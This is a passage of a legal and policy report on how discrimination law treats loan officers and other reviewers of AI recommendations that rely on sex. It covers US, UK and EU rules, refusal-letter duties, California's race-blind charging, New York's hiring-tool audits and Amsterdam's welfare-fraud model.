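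Title VII can also apply when sex didn't change the result. A rejected applicant wins if sex was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if there were other factors. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, she can't get damages or the job, but the court can still declare a violation and award legal fees. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no motivating-factor clause, so a woman whose loan the model would have refused with or without the sex term has a less certain claim.

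Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the organization can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A lender cannot use that defense for direct sex discrimination, even if its motives are good. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim free. The House of Lords ruled that this was direct discrimination, because women then reached pension age at 60 and men at 65.

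A rule against applicants from a women's college would more likely count as indirect discrimination. In the earlier example, the college predicted repayment only because its students were women, so a British bank would struggle to justify the rule.

In Britain, an officer who carries out an employer's discrimination can be personally liable along with the employer, unless the employer said the act was lawful and the officer reasonably relied on that statement. An officer who has read "sex: −0.8" in the explanation would find it harder to argue that it was reasonable to rely on the employer's statement.

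EU law makes the same distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and a 2004 directive applies it to women and men who buy goods and services, including loans. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums based on statistics. In 2018, a Finnish tribunal considered a lender's credit model that scored men below women and Finnish speakers below Swedish speakers. The lender had refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man who would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

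### When sex may lawfully count

A reviewer can sometimes legally follow a recommendation that relied on sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the sentence of Eric Loomis. The sentencing judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, which rated Loomis a high risk. Loomis argued, among other things, that the tool's use of gender violated his right to due process.

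The two sides couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender because the company kept its method secret. Loomis said the tool counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court decided the disagreement didn't matter. It reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so accounting for gender made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on gender in choosing the sentence.

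The court did restrict what judges could do with the scores. A score could not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. Any report containing one also had to carry written cautions, which told judges that:

- the company's secrecy prevented anyone from disclosing how the tool weighed its factors
- the tool compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin
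- some studies had questioned whether it rated minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- its makers had designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

A judge in Wisconsin therefore gets a form of model-level disclosure about race. But the cautions leave out gender, the attribute Loomis had complained about, and the judge doesn't learn from them how any attribute affected the defendant's own score. The cautions may not change sentences much, since the warnings in the experiments on reviewers seem to have had little effect.

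Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this to "patient care decision support tools," from printed flowcharts to AI. The regulation doesn't ban tools from using these attributes as inputs, but since May 2025 it has required hospitals and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that do and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

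The regulation doesn't require a hospital to tell the doctor at the bedside which sensitive attributes a model relied on, but somebody at the hospital has to know. Finding out will be harder once developers no longer have to supply HTI-1's model cards, which were an obvious source of this information.

### Overriding the refusal for this woman

The safest way to use the knowledge on a single application is to ask what the model would have recommended for a man with the same facts. In the worked example, he would have scored +0.7 and been recommended for approval. An officer who approves the woman for that reason has taken account of her sex, but only to cancel the model's use of it. No man is worse off, since a man with the same facts would also have got the loan.

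Overrides are riskier when officers apply them unevenly. The Regulation B commentary warns that disparate treatment can occur when a lender combines a scoring system with individual discretion. For example, an officer who cancels the sex term for White women but forgets to do so for Black women discriminates by race. The bank can reduce this risk by having officers record the score without the sex term each time they override, so that the next officer can apply the same correction.

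Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. They must also be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. Organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Credit assessment and recruitment count as high-risk. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law passed in July moved the date for such systems to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports.

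Article 14 doesn't specify when the officer should override the model. An override also doesn't fix the model, so it will still subtract 0.8 for the next woman.

### Approving women generally

An officer might respond to the bar by becoming more lenient toward every woman, much as participants did in the biography experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues.

Whether this is lawful depends on what the officer corrects. Canceling the sex term for every woman treats women and men alike, but approving women whose scores would be too low even without the term does not. One woman in the loan desk example scored −0.9 with the sex term and would have scored −0.1 without it, the same score an identical man would get. If the officer approves her because women have been treated unfairly but refuses the man, the man has a claim for disparate treatment. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department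 of Youth Services* (2025) that, in employment cases, members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

American lenders used to have one lawful way to favor women openly, through special-purpose credit programs for groups that would otherwise be denied credit. Since July 21, 2026, for-profit lenders cannot use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for them.

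The legal position is more awkward when the model uses a proxy. If the model subtracted 0.45 because an applicant attended a women's college, an officer who adds it back because she is a woman is using sex to undo the effect of a neutral factor. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had given its firefighters promotion exams, and no Black candidate scored high enough for the posts then open. The city threw out the results because it feared that Black firefighters would sue for disparate impact. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued instead, and won by five votes to four.

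The Court held that an employer may take such race-conscious action to avoid disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. Beyond a statistical gap, the employer needs strong evidence that the test was unrelated to the job or that the employer had refused to adopt an equally good alternative with less impact. The Court said that employers could still consider fairness to all groups while designing a test, before anyone takes it.

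That distinction gives the bank a reason to change the model rather than rely on officers. The bank can drop the college from the next version for every applicant, on the grounds that it adds no information about repayment beyond its link to sex. Its legal position would be weaker if it kept the college in the model and told officers to make allowances for women. In hiring, a separate clause of Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex, and this could apply to a recruiter who adds points to women's AI scores.

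In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ended the use of race as a factor in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The case concerned the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and Title VI, which binds organizations that receive federal money. The ruling doesn't directly govern how a private bank treats women, but the CFPB relied on it in arguing that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders toward unconstitutional balancing by race and sex. Opponents of the CFPB's rule answered that the case was about university admissions and didn't address disparate impact.

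British and EU law allow more help for disadvantaged groups, but they do not allow an officer to favor a group out of general sympathy. The Equality Act permits proportionate "positive action" to help people overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. In recruitment, an employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged group only if the candidates are equally qualified, and may not make this an automatic policy. The Court of Justice similarly rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), but accepted a preference in *Marschall* (1997) because the employer also had to consider each male candidate's circumstances. A bank that wanted to lend more to women would need a reasoned program and could not rely on its loan officers' habit of favoring them.

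### Stopping and reporting

Of the four choices, only reporting the model could also help the women whom other officers see. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Act bars lenders from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of consumer finance law, or who refuse to take part in one. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on this protection in 2025, but the statutory protection still applies. Title VII protects people who oppose discrimination in employment, and Britain's Equality Act protects those who allege a breach of it.

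An American lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. This deadline would still apply if software had held her case under split disclosure. The bank could recalculate her score without the sex term and decide her case at once, then take longer to repair the model.

If a bank keeps using the model after an officer complains, it can no longer plausibly call the discrimination an oversight, because American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. When the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems begin, an organization with reason to think that its system puts people's fundamental rights at risk will have to stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

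### What the bank must tell the applicant

A borrower refused credit in the United States has a right to the specific reasons, regardless of what the loan officer saw. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this right, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and to include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

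The commentary suggests that one way to choose the principal reasons is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed and see where she fell furthest below their average. The table applies this method to the worked example, using invented averages that assume half of the applicants who only just passed were women.

| | Her contribution | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
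|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Loan amount | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Employment | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Sex | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Her letter would have to give sex as the main reason and the loan amount as the second, so the bank would be admitting to illegal discrimination. If the letter gave only the loan amount, the bank would break the rule on reasons, and the discrimination would still be illegal. Rewording the letter can't solve this, so the bank has to change the model or the decision.

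The duty also limits how a bank can blind its officers. If an application fails because of its score, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the application passes scoring but the officer refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a gray area and the officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both. So if the officer can't see the sex term, someone with access to the full score must write or check the letters, which is possible under split disclosure.

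In a circular on AI, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons didn't match the real ones. The CFPB withdrew that circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms in May 2025 (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). The withdrawal didn't change Regulation B or the official commentary, so lenders still have a duty to give accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers who represent borrowers can still use the withdrawn guidance in court.

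EU law gives the applicant a different route to the same information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved." The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. The Court said she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, how her data had actually been used to reach that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

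This last suggestion is close to a swap test. For the woman in the worked example, the accurate answer would be that the model would have recommended approval if she had been a man. A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because it considers its method a trade secret. It has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

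This right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, but adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily avoid it. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score was itself such a decision if the lender drew strongly on the score. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword the GDPR's article on automated decisions, in a separate bill from the one that amended the AI Act.)

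Article 86 of the AI Act also gives anyone seriously affected by a high-risk system the right to ask the organization for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human makes the decision. Its start date is less clear than Article 14's. Article 86 is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, and the act's general start date was August 2, 2026. But it covers only systems that the postponed chapter classifies as high-risk, so an applicant may not be able to rely on it until December 2027.

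### What remains of disparate-impact enforcement

American regulators still pursue disparate treatment. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in fair-lending work and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A stored chart showing "sex: −0.8" is very direct evidence of that kind.

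The change matters much more for proxies. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order also told the attorney general to repeal or amend the Title VI regulations that allow such liability, and called for a review of pending cases (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

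Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. In May 2025, a month after the order, a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit against Workday, a maker of hiring software, to proceed as a nationwide collective action. The plaintiffs, who are suing under a separate law on age discrimination, say its tools disadvantaged applicants over 40.

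Lending law changed more, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never mentions disparate impact. The old rule relied on the act's legislative history, and the CFPB now argues that the text covers only disparate treatment. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on its proposal opposed it. The new commentary permits neutral criteria unless they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting a group. A bank that accidentally trained a model to penalize women's colleges would probably not violate this rule. The answer is less clear if the bank discovers the link and keeps using the model. A court could treat the bank's inaction as evidence of intent, although knowing about a harm is not the same as intending it.

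The groups that sued over the rule didn't ask the court to suspend it while the case continued, so lenders have to follow it for now. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal.

Lenders can still face liability under the Fair Housing Act and some states' laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that its model had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had given some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. A bank whose model uses applicants' colleges might therefore face considerable legal risk from a state even if it faces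 little from the CFPB.

### Does the law forbid telling the reviewer?

None of the laws on sex discrimination described above contains a general ban on telling an officer that a model relied on sex. A bank's lawyers might still advise it to hide the bar for sex because the law forbids officers to consider sex, but this confuses a limit on using an attribute with a limit on disclosing its use. American mortgage lenders have to ask most borrowers for their ethnicity, race and sex so that regulators can check for discrimination, and loan officers often collect the answers themselves.

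The section 1071 firewall restricts who may see small-business owners' answers about race and sex. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disabilities before a job offer, and requires them to keep medical information they collect later in separate, confidential files. An explanation listing "disability: −0.8" could show a hiring manager information the manager has no right to see.

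Sex is not special-category data under the GDPR, so a European bank can show the officer a bar for sex on ordinary legal grounds, although equality law forbids the bank to count an applicant's sex against her. A bar for ethnic origin is harder to justify, because showing it is itself a use of special-category data and needs one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent. The model's use of ethnic origin needs an exception too, so if the bank had no right to use that data, deleting the bar would remove only one of its two violations.

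These limits also cover data from which a sensitive attribute can be inferred. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's spouse could reveal sexual orientation, and so counted as processing special-category data. By the same logic, a written rationale containing a guess about an applicant's background based on her name, like those of Grok 4.1 Fast, could put special-category data on a review screen even though the bank had tried to keep it off.

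European law also gives reviewers some support in asking for more information. Article 14 doesn't require explanations to list sensitive attributes, but a bank that deletes the most important bar from an explanation and leaves the recommendation unchanged will have trouble claiming that the officer can interpret the output correctly. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a human reviewer must have the authority to change an automated decision and should consider all the relevant data. A regulator could decide that officers who approved scores without knowing what was in them hadn't reviewed them, and treat the decisions as solely automated.

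A bank has a good answer to this if it recalculates the score without sex before the officer sees it, because the score the officer reviews no longer includes the sex term.

### Does ignorance protect the organization?

Some organizations may prefer not to find out whether their models use a sensitive attribute, reasoning that nobody can accuse them of intending something they didn't know about. This argument became stronger in American lending in 2026. If liability depends on intent, a bank that never checks whether an applicant's college is a proxy for sex has less to explain than one that checks and does nothing. Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race and sex to test their own compliance. The CFPB declined to add anything about this to the rule, which gives cautious banks another reason not to check.

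The theory fails for a model with an explicit sex term, because the rule against using sex as a variable applies whether or not the officer or the chief executive knows what is in the model. The bank also has to know its scoring factors to write accurate refusal letters. Courts can add punitive damages when a lender acts in reckless disregard of the law, and the CFPB describes recklessness as a form of intentional behavior.

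A language model falls between these cases, because it may respond to an applicant's sex without having a variable for it. American courts have not settled whether a bank counts as intending such a bias if nobody there asked for it. If a swap test found that the model approved the same application in 40% of runs when the applicant was a woman and 60% when the applicant was a man, that would be strong evidence that the model treats women differently, but perhaps not that the bank meant it to.

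The law also gives lenders a reason to test. Regulation B protects the results of some self-tests from regulators and from applicants who sue, as long as the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending out pairs of pretend applicants, but not analyses of existing loan files, such as comparing past approval rates for women and men. A swap test on invented applications might therefore qualify.

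Ignorance protects an organization much less in Europe. A British claimant doesn't have to prove intent. If the facts suggest discrimination and the organization offers no adequate explanation, the court must find against it. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and minority civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than others, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that they could claim indirect discrimination without explaining the reason. The Court of Justice had similarly held in *Danfoss* (1989) that if a company's pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the company has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

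British public bodies must go further and look for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its trials of facial recognition, partly because the force had never satisfied itself that the software wasn't biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The court understood the commercial reasons for that, but held that the force still had a duty to check.

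## Have blind review and outside audits worked in practice?

If a bank hides from its loan officers how its model uses an applicant's sex, someone else has to notice when the model treats women unfairly. Three governments have tried related measures. California hides race from prosecutors while they make a first decision, New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, and Amsterdam tested a welfare-fraud model for bias while deciding whether to keep it.

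### California's two-step charging decision

California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2778 in 2022, and the law has applied to county and city prosecutors since January 1, 2025. It covers the decision whether to charge a suspect with a crime. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Software, or staff who play no part in the charging decision, remove direct signs of the race of suspects, victims and witnesses from the police officer's written account.
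2. A prosecutor who doesn't know the hidden facts reads this version and decides whether to bring a case at all, without choosing specific charges.
3. The prosecutor then reviews the full file, including any photographs and video, and makes the final decision.
4. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor records the change and explains it. Once the case is over, the office must disclose the record on request, unless a legal privilege protects it.
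5. The county collects the results, including the race of suspects whose decisions changed, and gives researchers anonymous data.

Offices may exempt homicides, hate crimes, domestic violence, sex crimes, gang crimes and several other types of cases. Guidelines that the California Attorney General's Office (2024) issued a year before the law took effect require the same prosecutor to make both decisions.

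The procedure resembles sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories, since the prosecutor commits to a view before learning the suspect's race. But it hides part of a file rather than a model's reasons, and no model recommends a charge. The law therefore provides no evidence of how reviewers respond to a biased recommendation when the explanation leaves out race, though it can show whether an institution can keep an attribute from its decision makers and whether anyone uses the records.

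### How well the redaction hides race

The research behind the law began with a pilot at the San Francisco district attorney's office in 2019. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes software that replaced names, places, physical descriptions and mentions of race with neutral labels. "Lucy Johnson," for example, became "[Victim 1]." To test it, a member of the research team read redacted reports in pairs, knowing that exactly one report in each pair involved a Black suspect, and identified that report about 70% of the time.

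A computer model given only the alleged crimes would have picked correctly 63% of the time, and one given the unredacted reports 92%. The human reader therefore did only slightly better than the model given just the crimes. However, a model given the redacted reports reached 75%, so those reports still contained clues that the human reader missed.

Prosecutors now use a successor based on a language model, which processed at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), its developers, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, tested it on 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions. After redaction, 3.3% of the written accounts still contained something the law requires offices to remove. The tests also revealed fixable mistakes, such as overlooking "B/M," a police abbreviation for a Black male.

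A bigger weakness is that the law doesn't require offices to hide locations. A neighborhood can be a strong proxy for race, so the developers chose to remove locations anyway. They then estimated how easily a reader could tell which of two cases from the same county involved a non-White suspect, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| What the reader sees | Chance of picking the right case |
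|---|---|
| The full account | 82.1% |
| What remains after the legally required redactions | 70.2% |
| What remains after the tool's extra redactions | 62.7% |
| Basic facts such as the county and alleged offense | 52.9% |

The prosecutor has to know the facts in the last row, so 52.9% is the practical minimum. The legally required redactions close about 41% of the gap between the full account and that minimum, and the tool closes about 66%. These figures assume the software makes no mistakes. They also come from a language model's assessment of the clues, and a prosecutor with years of experience in one county might be better or worse at guessing.

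Hiding race could also make decisions more equal but worse. Walia and colleagues suggest that in a county where most suspects belong to one minority, a prosecutor who can't see race may picture every suspect as a member of that group and treat them all more harshly.

### Has it changed who gets charged?

In the San Francisco pilot, prosecutors eventually charged 57% of suspects whose cases had a blind review and 52% of the others. After Chohlas-Wood and colleagues adjusted for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with blind review. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 1.4, so the pilot could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Records from the previous six years showed little sign that the office treated similar suspects differently by race, so there was little disparity for blinding to reduce.

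Before adjustment, prosecutors charged 68% of Hispanic suspects after a blind review and 51% without one. For Black suspects the rates were 52% and 56%, and for White suspects 55% and 49%. The large difference for Hispanic suspects may reflect which cases got a blind review, because supervisors could reassign cases and prosecutors could skip the blind step. After adjustment, the effect of blind review for Hispanic suspects didn't differ significantly from the effect for White suspects, but the estimate was very imprecise.

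The pilot also shows how often prosecutors change their minds once they see the full file.

| | Finally charged | Finally dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| First decision was to charge | 187 | 95 |
| First decision was to dismiss | 49 | 85 |

Prosecutors reversed their initial decisions in 144 of 416 cases, or 35%. These reversals aren't evidence of racial bias, because the prosecutors also saw photographs, video and later reports for the first time. To find bias, an auditor would have to compare reversals across racial groups. Suppose prosecutors dropped 34% of their initial decisions to charge for one group and 29% for another. The auditor would need about 1,350 such decisions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small county would take years to collect that many, so the auditor would need records from several counties.

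Yolo County, California, built blind review into its case management system in 2021 and became the model for the state law. That year, its district attorney, Jeff Reisig, said there was no sign of prosecutors changing their decisions after learning a suspect's race (Route Fifty, *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm*, 2021). Reisig later told Poggio (2025), in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif*, that a study of the county's data had found no statistically significant variation in charging by race. That result doesn't show that blinding improved prosecutors' decisions, since they may have been just as even-handed before.

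A randomized trial should give a better answer. In the registered plan for *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) proposed assigning about 49,000 cases at five offices to blind or ordinary review. The trial would have an 81% chance of detecting the effect if Black and Hispanic suspects were charged at a rate 2.75 percentage points higher than others and blinding removed nine-tenths of that gap. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended and that its results might complement or complicate their own findings. For now, the small San Francisco pilot provides the best measurement of blinding's effect on charging.

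### San Francisco's missing $1.4 million

San Francisco stopped using blind review after a few months because of the pandemic and changes in leadership. After the practice became compulsory, District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said her office couldn't start without about $1.4 million more a year. The money would pay for $200,000 of software, six paralegals and another attorney, according to Government Technology's *Shifting to ‘Race-Blind’ Prosecutions Can Hinge on County District Attorneys’ Technology*.

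Santa Clara County expected to spend about $4.3 million on blind review, partly because it was connecting and replacing several computer systems. Sutter County expected to spend much less, $21,120 in the 2025–26 financial year. The researchers supply their software free, but Poggio reports that offices using it informally estimated that cases with a blind review took about 20% more time.

When Walia and colleagues asked all 58 counties in early 2025, five said they weren't complying with the law and seven didn't reply. The law sets no penalty for ignoring it, and the attorney general's office told reporters that it didn't know how many offices had yet to start.

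On August 14, 2026, the Commission on State Mandates, which decides whether California must repay local governments for the cost of state laws, ruled six to nothing for the City of Sacramento and the counties of Santa Clara and Sutter. Local governments can claim costs going back to July 2023 for redacting the police account, making the blind decision, keeping records and collecting data. They can't claim for the second review, which prosecutors already had to do, or for disclosing records to the public. The decision weakens the financial excuse for not complying, but it doesn't assign anyone to check whether offices comply.

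### Bias that enters before the prosecutor

Public defenders object that blind charging starts too late. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender in Alameda County, told Poggio that the cases still come from overpoliced neighborhoods that are mostly Black and brown. If police find drugs on a Black driver they wouldn't have searched if he were White, the redacted report describes a real offense. The resulting charge still reflects the bias in the search, even if the prosecutor doesn't know the driver's race. Chohlas-Wood agrees that blind charging can't fix disparities in arrests.

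Blind review could even stop prosecutors from correcting for bias. Tambornino's *Justice without Sight* discusses Hannah Shaffer's study of 336,000 cases in North Carolina. In cases handled by prosecutors who attributed racial disparities to bias, Black defendants with criminal records went to prison less often than White defendants who looked similar on paper. Shaffer warns that hiding race would prevent these prosecutors from making such allowances, much as anonymous résumés stopped some French employers from favoring minority candidates. California's second review leaves prosecutors some room to make allowances, but they would have to explain in writing why they dropped the case after learning more about the suspect.

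Loan officers face the same problem if the bank's records reflect past discrimination. Hiding an applicant's sex from the officer does not correct for a salary that is low because an employer underpaid her.

### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions to have an independent auditor test the tool every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or gives them a score above the median. The audit must also report each group's "impact ratio," the figure used in the four-fifths rule. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and the audits don't have to cover age or disability.

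For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which governs automated hiring tools. Only 18 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. The investigators couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

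An employer in New York can therefore argue that its tool needs no audit because a recruiter treats the score as just one factor among several. If that argument succeeds, no auditor checks for what the reviewer can't see, which is the auditor's role under split disclosure.

Employers also have a financial reason to avoid publishing bad results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with worse figures may have kept them private.

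In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report finding 116 audits by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which made changes over time hard to track.

Many audits also had incomplete data, because applicants hadn't given their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced eight of them. If all 40 were women, the true rate for women would be 53 out of 140, or 38%, and the ratio would fall to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80.

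The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published their study. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer used. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

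The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Such enforcement could lead employers to publish more audits, but a tool with a poor impact ratio would still satisfy Local Law 144.

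### Amsterdam stops its own model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review described it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), after the city gave reporters unusual access to the system. Officials wanted to avoid another childcare benefits scandal, so they left nationality and sex out of the model. It used 15 other characteristics, such as applicants' assets and whether they had received benefits before.

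The city's tests still found that the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Its developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases during training, which largely removed the gap. When they tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city ended the project.

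The city found both biases because it could compare many decisions and knew the applicants' nationality and sex. The second result shows that a fairness test before launch isn't enough, since the adjusted model had looked acceptable on past cases.

A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the project because its members didn't want the city to treat people who asked for help as potential fraudsters. Equal error rates wouldn't address that objection.

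### Why Amsterdam's tests mattered

The three arrangements gave the people checking for bias very different powers.

| | California | New York City | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Counties must collect results and share anonymous data with researchers | Auditors depend on employers and software suppliers, and some applicants' race or sex is missing | The city had the model, the applications and data on nationality and sex |
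| Power to stop the system | No penalty for offices that don't comply | The city can fine employers that use a tool without a recent audit, but a bad result doesn't bar the tool | City leaders could end the project, and did |
| Publication | Offices disclose changed decisions on request after a case ends | Employers post summaries on their own websites | The city opened the system to reporters |
| Remedy for people already affected | None under AB 2778 | No right to sue under Local Law 144 | Ending the pilot protected future applicants |

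Amsterdam's tests mattered because the people who ran them had the necessary data and reported to officials who could stop the model. Stopping it was also fairly easy because it was still a pilot and caseworkers could do their jobs without it. A New York employer with a bad audit must either publish evidence against itself or decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. Auditors there need a way to find unreported tools, and the Comptroller's 17 possible violations suggest that an active search would find many more.

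Amsterdam's example is limited evidence for outside audits because the city tested its own model and reporters investigated afterward. The childcare scandal had also given Dutch officials a strong reason to take a bad result seriously. A bank that makes money from its lending model might explain the same result away, so its auditor would need authority independent of the managers who run the model.

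All three arrangements did the least for people who had already been harmed. In California, a defendant may have another remedy under the separate Racial Justice Act, which lets courts overturn convictions based partly on charging statistics. The new county records might supply some of that evidence, but the defendant has to bring the claim. The American transplant network did more for Black kidney patients by having hospitals restore their lost waiting time.
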